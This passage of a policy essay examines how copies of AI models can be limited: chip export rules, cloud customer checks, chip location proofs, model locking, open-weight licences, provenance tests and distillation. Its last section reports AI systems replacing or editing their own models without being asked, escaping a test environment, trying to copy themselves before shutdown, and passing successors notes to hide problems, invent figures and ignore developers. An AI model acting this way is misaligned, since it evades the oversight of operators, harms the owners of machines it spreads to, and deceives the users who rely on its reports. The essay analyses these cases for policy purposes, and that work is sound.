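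A second dispute is over whether past shipments broke a separate rule, which since October 2023 has required a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China or another restricted country. BIS now maintains that this rule "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments that go to such companies. In its view, the rule also applies if such a company bought the chips indirectly or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

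Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier deployments contestable. The claims are easier to defend if a Chinese company paid for the chips through an intermediary. If the company only rented the chips, the operator could have relied on BIS's opinions that renting out capacity wasn't an export.

If BIS's reading holds, the two rules cover different rentals. A Chinese company that rents 20% of a data centre with 10,000 H100s can use 2,000 chips, which exceeds the new threshold, but its share does not meet the older rule's 50% test. A company that rents 60% of a data centre with 500 H100s can use only 300 chips, which is below the new threshold, but the older rule would apply.

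### Customer checks by cloud companies

The November rule makes chip suppliers ask how data centres screen their customers. A more direct approach is to require cloud companies to do the screening. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), drawing on banks' identity checks. Cloud companies would verify who their largest customers are, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which officials would adjust over time. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a seller has little control over a chip after delivery.

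Such a scheme could also cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. It would need some central record, because no single cloud company can see that a customer has rented 400 chips from each of two competitors. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of chips alongside customer checks, which would help show who controls the hardware but not necessarily who is renting it at a given time.

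Of the three levers beyond the data-centre rule, customer checks are the closest to ready. Cloud companies already know who they bill and for how many chip-hours. Governments have begun to rely on such checks. A US rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) made them a condition for certain chip exports to China, requiring the receiving company to have rigorous procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

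Resellers and shell companies are the main practical weakness in chip controls. A cloud company may know that its customer is a broker in Singapore without knowing who uses the chips. Finding out requires asking brokers for their customer lists, which are commercially sensitive, and checking that the lists are complete.

Customers may also worry that a cloud company will read their data. Heim and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that it usually wouldn't need to. Information that cloud companies largely already have can indicate how much computing power a job has used and whether it is training a model or running one. Relying on this information makes checks less intrusive, but also limits what they can reveal about copies. For example, a cloud company might establish that a customer is running models on 700 chips without learning whether the customer is running 50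 copies of a stolen frontier model or 700 copies of a harmless small one.

### Checking where chips are

Export licences depend on destination, so smugglers have a reason to send chips somewhere other than the declared destination. The November rule addresses this mainly through paperwork. It requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports giving the product, quantity, TPP and final destination (National Law Review, 2026). Because these reports record only the intended destination, they can't show where the chips are a year later.

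A chip could help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away (300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2). It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the secret key and using it on another device. The method is too coarse to show whether a chip has moved from Singapore to a Malaysian city across the strait.

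In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that uses timing to locate chips. The basic technology is therefore fairly mature, but a voluntary version is of limited use against smugglers, who can choose not to install it.

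Buyers may suspect that a chip that reports its location could also be shut down remotely. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. A location check doesn't require access to a customer's data or models, but a foreign government would have to trust the manufacturer's assurance that the chip has no such access or inspect the design.

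Even a perfect location check wouldn't limit remote copying. A chip can be in the Malaysian building named on its licence while a company in Shanghai runs copies of a model on it. Location checks make it harder to move chips secretly, so they support the remote-access rule but can't replace it.

### Locking a model to a key

Neither of these levers affects stored copies. Model locking could, because it would make the weights unusable without a key. Al Ramiah and colleagues include it among hardware controls on computing power. One version would work like the encrypted execution that developers can use on a cloud company's machines, except that an outside authority would hold the key. To start a replica, an operator would need the authority's approval, and the key would work only on the approved chips and expire after, say, 30 days.

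The authority could then limit replicas by limiting keys. If it issued keys for 140 chips, only ten replicas of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model could run at once, however many encrypted copies people had made. Even the developer would need the authority's permission to run the model.

The lock fails if anyone has an unencrypted copy. Developers normally handle unencrypted weights during training, so they could keep a version outside the scheme unless training also took place in protected hardware. The lock also can't control open-weight models, because their weights are already public. A stricter design would make chips refuse any model that the authority hadn't signed. That would stop a thief with unencrypted weights, but it would also require a student to get a signature for every fine-tuned model. The chip would also have trouble recognising a model, because running a model consists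 largely of the same multiplications as many scientific calculations.

Offline licensing, another proposed mechanism, would avoid that problem. The chip would perform a licensed amount of computation and then stop until its owner entered a new code. The authority could cap an operator's total computation without the chips having to identify what they were calculating. But the operator could still use that allowance for a hundred unapproved successors instead of one approved model.

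Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy. Chips already in use would probably lack the necessary features, so a scheme that started with new chips would leave existing ones out for years. The authority's key store would also be an extremely valuable target, because an attacker who broke in could unlock every model in the scheme. Model locking offers the most direct control over individual copies but is also the furthest from practical use.

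### Small models and ordinary computers

Every limit on chips weakens as models become more efficient. If better software halved the number of chips needed for a given task each year, then after three years 757 H100s would do work that now takes about 6,000 (757 × 2³). Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such gains to make any fixed training threshold outdated. They suggest that experts revise it regularly and lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. BIS could lower its threshold too, but each reduction would bring additional ordinary businesses under the rule.

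Some useful models already run outside data centres, such as the compressed 27-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop. Compressed to the same 4 bits per parameter, the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would take 525 gigabytes and fit on 22 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. It would run slowly, because the cards exchange data much more slowly than data-centre chips, but the data-centre rule wouldn't stop people from running either model on this hardware.

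Chip controls are a reasonable way to limit mass deployment, but a poor way to stop a single dangerous copy. A criminal who wants help writing attack code may need only one replica, and no plausible limit on chips will prevent that. A company or government that wants 10,000 replicas of the large model needs about 140,000 H100s. A purchase of that size is very hard to hide from the manufacturer, and the electricity supply is also very hard to hide.

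Extending chip controls to ordinary computers would be hard to justify. Data-centre operators are businesses that already keep records of their customers and power use. To limit replicas on laptops and gaming cards, the government would need to know what people run at home, or require approval each time a computer loads a model. Either would mean monitoring hundreds of millions of people to find the few running something dangerous, and those few would have the strongest reason to use an older machine without the check.

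## Who answers for copies outside the developer's hands?

Chip controls don't restrict a small model running on a laptop, and if its weights are public, its developer can't control it either. Until the weights are published, the developer decides who may copy or alter them and where they run. After that, anyone with a copy can move it to another country, fine-tune it or pass it to a friend without the developer knowing.

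A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI couldn't do this with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the model's weights.

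Responsibility is also harder to assign when something goes wrong. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model, a hobbyist in Brazil fine-tunes it to stop refusing requests, and a German firm offers the result to customers. Each shaped the system, but none controlled all of it. Under the EU's test for modifiers, the hobbyist would probably not count as the provider of a new model.

### What a licence can require

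A developer can attach conditions to published weights through a licence. Permissive open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change and redistribute the files, and require little more than including the licence and notices with any copies. A custom licence, such as the one for Meta's Llama models, can also forbid certain uses through an acceptable use policy.

Most popular models have no acceptable use policy. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2026. They found an explicit licence for 85% and an acceptable use policy for 21.2%. Permissive licences covered 61.4%. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, publishes a usage policy but doesn't mention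 it in the models' documentation or licences.

Enforcing an open-source licence normally falls to the developer, who would have to sue. Such a licence is a copyright licence, and copyright requires a human author. Chae and colleagues think copyright is unlikely to protect model weights because a training run calculates them, although no court has settled the question. If they are right, nobody needs the developer's copyright permission to copy the files, and the licence's conditions bind only as a contract.

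A contract binds the people who agreed to it. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have seen any terms. A usage policy may also conflict with the licence it accompanies. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without restricting the purpose of use, so a developer who adds a separate list of forbidden uses is trying to withdraw rights the licence has already granted.

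The developer would also have to discover the breach, and it can't see what people do with the weights on their own machines. A licence is therefore most useful against a company that sells a product openly and has something to lose in court. It does very little to stop an anonymous user who wants help with a crime.

### Before the weights go out

A developer loses most of its control once it publishes a model's weights, so its best opportunity to reduce harm comes before then. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to the model among the most important techniques.

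Filtering removes texts on dangerous subjects before training, so the model never learns the material. In research by the institute, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training, which someone can undo in minutes with a few dozen examples. But Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which one version of filtering was ineffective. They conclude that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for simple tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It is also unclear whether filtering can remove knowledge of hacking without removing knowledge of how to defend against it.

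An audit with full access lets testers fine-tune the model to see whether it can be made dangerous. Testers who can only ask it questions learn how the published version behaves, but not what someone could later turn it into. Tse and colleagues add that developers should set stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because they can't rely on monitoring or account suspensions to deal with risks the tests miss.

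A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with hosted access and publishing the weights later. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In those 11 days, Moonshot could see how people used the model and reconsider publishing the weights, but that is a short time for a serious study of what the model can do in biology or cyberattacks. Gated downloads, where the developer checks who is asking for the files, help only while every recipient keeps the files private. That can easily fail, as it did when Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023.

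Documentation could at least warn the next user. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, 99.6% had a model card, the standard document describing a model, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Many cards state that a model may produce harmful content without explaining how it was tested. They also rarely disclose which other models supplied training data or feedback, so users often can't tell where a model's behaviour came from.

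### Tracing a variant to its base

When a model card omits a model's ancestry, investigators can try to infer it. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena (2025) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. The test needs only the models' answers, so investigators can use it on a model running on someone else's server.

The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated models, then records the next token each one produces. For *n* prompts, the agreement between suspect *S* and parent *P* is:

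*a*(*S*, *P*) = (number of prompts on which *S* and *P* give the same token) ÷ *n*

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, because many sentences have an obvious next word. The test therefore asks whether the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more than with any of the unrelated models. Suppose it agrees with the parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 500. The average rate is 0.56, so the standard error of the difference, treating the two rates as independent, is:

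√(2 × 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The observed difference of 0.12 is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester repeats the comparison for every unrelated model and corrects for the number of comparisons.

On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. That means 5–10% of the models it flagged as derived were not, and it missed 10–20% of those that were. Precision can be much lower when derived models are rare. For example, a test might flag 85% of derived models and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 models, half of them derived, it would flag 425 correctly and 25 wrongly. If only 50 were derived, it would flag about 43 correctly and 48 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged models would not be derived.

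The test becomes less reliable the more someone fine-tunes a model, because its answers resemble the parent's less and less, until the agreement is no higher than for an unrelated model. The test can also wrongly point to copying. Two models may agree unusually often because their developers used similar data, or because one learned from the other's answers, so high agreement suggests a connection but doesn't prove that anyone copied the files.

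An investigator who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. A fine-tuned model's weights usually closely resemble its parent's, although someone trying to hide the connection can rearrange parts of the network without changing its answers. Before release, a developer can also give the weights a watermark, a hidden pattern that it can later look for with a secret key. The UK AI Security Institute compares such methods to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, since people can evade them with some effort but many won't. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the websites that distribute models to adopt these methods as part of their systems.

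### How far copies spread

A published model can have many descendants. By mid-2026, Alibaba's Qwen family had passed one billion downloads and was the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to the National Law Review. Gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

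These figures don't show how many copies are running. A company whose test system downloads a new copy 50 times a day adds 18,250 downloads a year, perhaps without keeping any of them running. Another company can download the files once and load them on 500 machines. Some people never run what they download, while others get their copies from colleagues or other websites. A total for a model family also combines many versions and sizes, from models that run on phones to ones that need a rack of chips.

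Usage figures from a hosting service come closer, but they cover only that service. OpenRouter passes requests to many models, and Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens it processed in mid-2026. That figure wouldn't include tokens from a bank running Qwen on its own servers.

### Where export controls can act

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

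A published model file isn't a promising place to apply controls. American export rules don't cover published software and technology, and 4E091, the short-lived control on model weights, normally exempted even a private model built from a public one. According to the National Law Review, the exemption ended only if the extra training took more than both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If that model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer could have added up to 5 × 10²⁵ of its own and kept the result outside the control.

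A government has more power just before a model's weights are published, while one company still holds the files. In the United States, using that power could conflict with the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the Constitution probably doesn't protect weights as speech, but that restricting their open release would still be a prior restraint.

In October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of weights and other core technology for its most advanced models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the restrictions would apply to models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, presents the data and the technical thresholds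 as separate grounds for control, and adds a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Only Shivam's reading would cover a very large model trained without important data.

China's commerce ministry said its proposed controls would exclude technology already in the public domain and allow open-source exports once the exporter had registered them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The consultation ran until 15 November, but a temporary duty to register took effect on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that this duty covers licensing technology abroad, and that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a metal. Publishing weights under an open licence might trigger the duty. If it did, the ministry would know about a release in advance, but not about the copies people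 made afterwards.

After publication, a government can still put pressure on companies, and American policy has moved in this direction. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). By July 2026 Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to them. An essay in Lawfare in September discussed plans to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and a letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others opposing broad restrictions.

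An Entity List designation could make it harder for a developer to train its next model, but it wouldn't remove the current one from anybody's disk. Liability for hosting would affect cloud companies that offer the model to many customers, which could reduce its use considerably. It would have much less effect on a company running the weights on its own machines.

### The case for open release

Open weights let researchers do some studies of how a model works that a hosted model doesn't allow, because those studies require access to the model's internal numbers. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims against what they find. Casper and colleagues, who emphasise the risks of open weights, note that the release of China's DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Publishing weights without the training data still leaves much unexplained, including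 how the model acquired a particular behaviour.

Open weights also put pressure on prices, because any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that this discourages investment in frontier models, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay from the International Center for Law & Economics. The essay replies that free substitutes pose little threat if customers still want to pay for frontier abilities, and that if they don't, the extra ability isn't worth the price to them. That is a good answer about products people already buy, but it doesn't address whether a developer would spend billions on a model whose abilities competitors could soon offer for less.

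The argument for independence became much more persuasive in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that such an off switch would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model this way. Just Security adds that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend on expensive closed ones. But users who have the current weights still depend on the developer for the next version, and a government could block its release.

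The main drawback of open release is that dangerous abilities become public soon after closed models acquire them. American government evaluators put leading Chinese open-weight models roughly six to eight months behind the frontier in mid-2026. If the gap is the same for writing attack code, which it may not be, weights with something like Mythos 5's abilities could be public by early 2027, without its filters and with no way to withdraw them. Still, open release seems easy to justify for most models, but very hard to justify for one that testers can turn into a capable attacker with modest fine-tuning.

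### A successor without the files

Distillation can produce a successor even if the weights never leave the developer, so developers try to prevent it by contract. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms have a similar rule.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of breaking its rules by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion, far less than the trillions used in pretraining but more than enough to fine-tune a model to imitate particular skills. Anthropic could tell from its records what the account users asked, but not what anyone later did with the answers.

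DeepSeek had faced similar suspicions about OpenAI's models in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web text, which includes text written by other AI systems. This makes similarities between models harder to interpret, because a model can pick up another's phrasing even if its developer never used the other model. Training on web text wouldn't explain the millions of organised requests that Anthropic alleges.

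American copyright law probably doesn't treat a distilled model as a copy. The new model contains none of the original's files, and Chae and colleagues doubt that copyright protects either weights or AI-generated answers. But they list distilled models among the possible "derivative works" that licences may try to cover. When DeepSeek trained other developers' open-weight models on R1's answers, every developer involved had published its terms, so the distilled models carry both DeepSeek's MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from.

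If a customer breaks a developer's terms by distilling its closed model, the developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract. But if the customer publishes the distilled model's weights, anyone can download a partial imitation of the original. The developer has a much weaker claim against people who download it, since they never agreed to the terms.

American officials have looked for a remedy outside copyright. After Kimi K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Sanctions wouldn't require a court to decide that one model is a copy of another. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce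 foreseeable risks. Developers would then answer for what their models can do, even if no one could prove how the models learned it.

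## What if an AI system makes the copy itself?

Licences, custody rules and chip controls all assume that a person makes the copy, but AI agents can now carry out some of the steps themselves. Different people must give permission for an agent to open extra sessions, to replace the model it runs on and to install itself on another machine, though people often call all three self-replication.

### Helpers, replacements and copies

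An agent that starts helper agents is usually doing what its operator designed it to do. A coding agent might open ten sessions, give each one part of a task and combine the results. Opening sessions doesn't move any files. The operator can decide in advance how many helpers the agent may start, how long they may run and which tools they get. Permission to start helpers doesn't cover everything the helpers do, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when agents in one of its evaluations broke into Hugging Face.

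An agent that replaces its own model changes every later session that runs on it. The agent needs two permissions, one to train a new version and one to put it into service. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of such agents, counts a system as self-evolving only if the agent decides when to change and what to modify, without a person approving each step. The operator approves the process once, when setting it up, and may never see the individual changes.

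To copy itself to another machine, an agent needs the consent of whoever controls the weights and of whoever owns the machine. With an open-weight model, the licence usually already permits the copying. If an agent breaks into a company's server and installs Qwen there, the break-in is a crime in most countries, even though the copying may be lawful under Qwen's licence.

Some agents could spread without copying any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. Such an agent needs to copy only the text files, which hold its instructions and notes, and can then use the same hosted model from its new location. The agent is much easier to copy than a set of weights, but also easier to stop, because the company that hosts the model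 can close the account. The essay describes such agents as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but compares the harm they could do to that of computer viruses.

### A repair that replaced the model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes an experiment in which an agent replaced its own model during routine maintenance. The system used one open-weight model in two roles. One instance ran an application that translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented. A second instance, loaded from the same weights, powered a coding agent that maintained the application. The model was one of Alibaba's Qwen family, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*.

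At first, the application got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers to their kelp queries and asked it to make sure the system handled them. The agent could change the application's code, but it also had the weights, training tools and a way to put a new model into service, none of which the instruction mentioned. The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it and installed the result. Since the agent and the application used the same weights, future instances of the agent would also run on the new model.

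Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning if they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely if the application's code offered a clear way to fix the problem. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at carrying the replacement through to installing a new model.

The setup made retraining an attractive choice, since no model could have learned an invented language beforehand. A human engineer with the same tools might well have fine-tuned the model too. The result is still worrying because it can happen without the agent wanting to change itself. An instruction that names a goal and leaves the method open is enough, and that is how people normally ask for repairs.

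The new model also had changes that nobody had requested. Irregular had planted six made-up values in the training material, including an API key (a password for software), an email address and a home address. The updated model could reproduce those three without access to the original material (TechRadar doesn't report the same for the other three). In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent fine-tuned the model again, and the refusals disappeared. In both cases, the change affected every service that shared the model.

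Irregular proposes two kinds of control. One determines whether an agent may modify the model as part of its task, and the other covers evaluation and approval of the new model before it goes into service. The second is already familiar from weight security. A server that loads only files with a signed hash would have rejected the fine-tuned model, provided that the agent couldn't sign files itself. The operator could then let the agent train any number of candidates while a person decided which one to install. The AI Act and SB 53 would not have required this check, because a small fine-tuning job on an open-weight model falls far below their computing thresholds.

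### Models that edit their own weights

Irregular's agent used ordinary training tools. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors at six American universities described a model that changed its own weights without training, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The researchers gave an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace for running code. In each session, the model could test its edits on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing them. Because the researchers designed the task for this purpose, the experiment shows what the model could do when asked.

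In the main group of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by four points, and the gain from the third was too small to distinguish from chance. Each session began with the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The paper had not been peer-reviewed.

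*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents that carry out long tasks in a simulated environment. Again, only the 27-billion-parameter model found an edit that lasted. The edit was a rank-one update to a single layer, the smallest kind of low-rank correction, which takes only 16,384 numbers (2 × 8,192) for a table of 8,192 × 8,192 weights. The edited agent still completed more tasks in fewer steps, so a reviewer can't judge a change like this by its size.

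Fan and colleagues ask for a person to approve every model that another model makes. That would be easy with eight sessions, but each session takes only a few hours on a single chip. At three hours per session, a company with 100 chips could run 800 a day. If the model again submitted three edits in every eight sessions, reviewers would receive 300 candidates a day. The company would have to let software discard most of them and have people approve only the few it wanted to use.

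### Can a model copy itself to another machine?

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 test suite, breaks self-replication into parts. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. The researchers told the models what to do in each task and simplified the settings, for example by giving weights only simple protection. The institute reported that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in nine when it faced only the hardest versions.

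Those scores are more generous than they look, because they count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.067

A model can therefore reach 50% on a task that it fails 14 times out of 15. It would also have to complete the parts in sequence, and with a 50% chance at each of four stages, it would get through all of them about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The AI Security Institute cautions that success on every part would not guarantee success on the whole. Models did well at renting computing power through a provider's website but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running. In a December 2025 report on AI trends, the institute put the best models' success rate on such tests above 60%, up from about 5% in 2023, but thought real-world attempts were unlikely to succeed.

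Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process in 2025, under much easier conditions. They connected each model to software that let it run commands, told it to replicate itself, and counted a success if a separate copy was running at the end. Eleven of 32 systems succeeded, including one with only 14 billion parameters. In the basic test, the systems already had their own files and a machine to run them on, so they didn't need to break in anywhere or pay for chips. The team also reported some cases in which a system copied itself without being explicitly told to.

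In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, added a break-in. An agent had to find a security flaw in another computer on a test network, gain control of it, and start a working model there with a copy of the agent's software and instructions. Palisade told the models to do this and had planted the flaws.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
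|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The 81% measures how often Opus 4.6 broke into a machine and installed Qwen, a different, openly available model. Opus did not copy itself, and the agent had no access to Opus's weights, which were on servers that Anthropic controls. A copy of Qwen could attack another machine in turn, but only with Qwen's abilities. If Opus installed Qwen3.6-27B, and that copy then succeeded at its own rate of 33%, one attempt at each step would produce a second copy about 27% of the time (0.81 × 0.33). Repeated attempts would raise the odds.

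### Televisions and ovens

Palisade's smaller Qwen model ran on a data-centre chip, which a cloud company can switch off. Anthropic's researchers asked whether a model could instead spread through household devices. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from doing so.

Their first experiment tested the hardware. They bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in total, and split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across them, two layers per box, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. If an agent needed 100,000 tokens to take over its next set of devices, generating them would take about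 three days (100,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 256,000 seconds). Zhou and Freeman likewise expect such a system to need days to double in number.

The second experiment tested the copying on eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four of five trials. The researchers made the break-in trivial and called the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a television box. According to *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), from the partisan outlet Freedom Bunker, it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. If so, this test has the same limitation as Palisade's result for Opus, since a capable model spread a less capable one.

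Models that do fit on such devices, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When each generation of Qwen3.5-9B could read notes from earlier generations, the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. The weights stayed the same throughout, so a test of one fresh instance could underestimate what successive copies can do.

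No experiment showed a small model spreading by itself across real household devices, as Gulf News points out in *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and thought small models that carry their own weights might follow soon after. Extending the trend by a few months is reasonable, but a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still be one that succeeds when the break-in is trivial.

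### How worrying are the results?

The most common objection is that a model that can copy itself may not be inclined to. In nearly all of these trials, researchers told the model to copy itself or another model, and there is much less evidence about what models do unasked. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes a simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it would be shut down. Scientists linked to Alibaba said in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. These are isolated cases, and neither shows a model spreading from machine to machine.

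OpenAI has found a milder form of the behaviour, in which models tried to influence the instances that would continue their work. During long tasks, its systems periodically write a summary so that the next instance can continue without the full history. Some summaries included instructions to hide problems from the user, according to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026). One model that couldn't find the data for a financial table told its successor to invent plausible figures and admit this only if the user asked. During the development of GPT-6 Astra, one instance used its summary to urge the next to ignore its developer's instructions, and another tried to pass on an AI personality independent of companies and governments.

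The later instances apparently ignored those two messages, but in another case the next instance obeyed. OpenAI searched its training data and found 27 summaries that encouraged the next instance to get around its rules, and says it has since fixed the problem. None of these cases involved copying weights, but they weaken the assumption that a model treats each session as a separate job. They also arose during ordinary work, not in a test of self-replication.

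The objection about inclination also matters less than it first seems, because a criminal who wanted a self-spreading model could tell it to spread, as the researchers did. Criminals already build botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. One botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices, mostly television boxes.

A second doubt is that the test targets may have been too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Futurism, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much weaker results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also noted that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be conspicuous. His argument is strong for large models in well-run companies, especially if they limit outbound data, but weaker for small models in private homes. At 4 bits per parameter, a nine-billion-parameter model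 takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about as much as a film, and few households monitor their traffic.

Success on Palisade's test rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from zero to 33% for OpenAI's, according to an outside expert quoted by Live Science. The targets' weak security makes all these figures higher than they would be in practice, but it doesn't explain why they rose so much.

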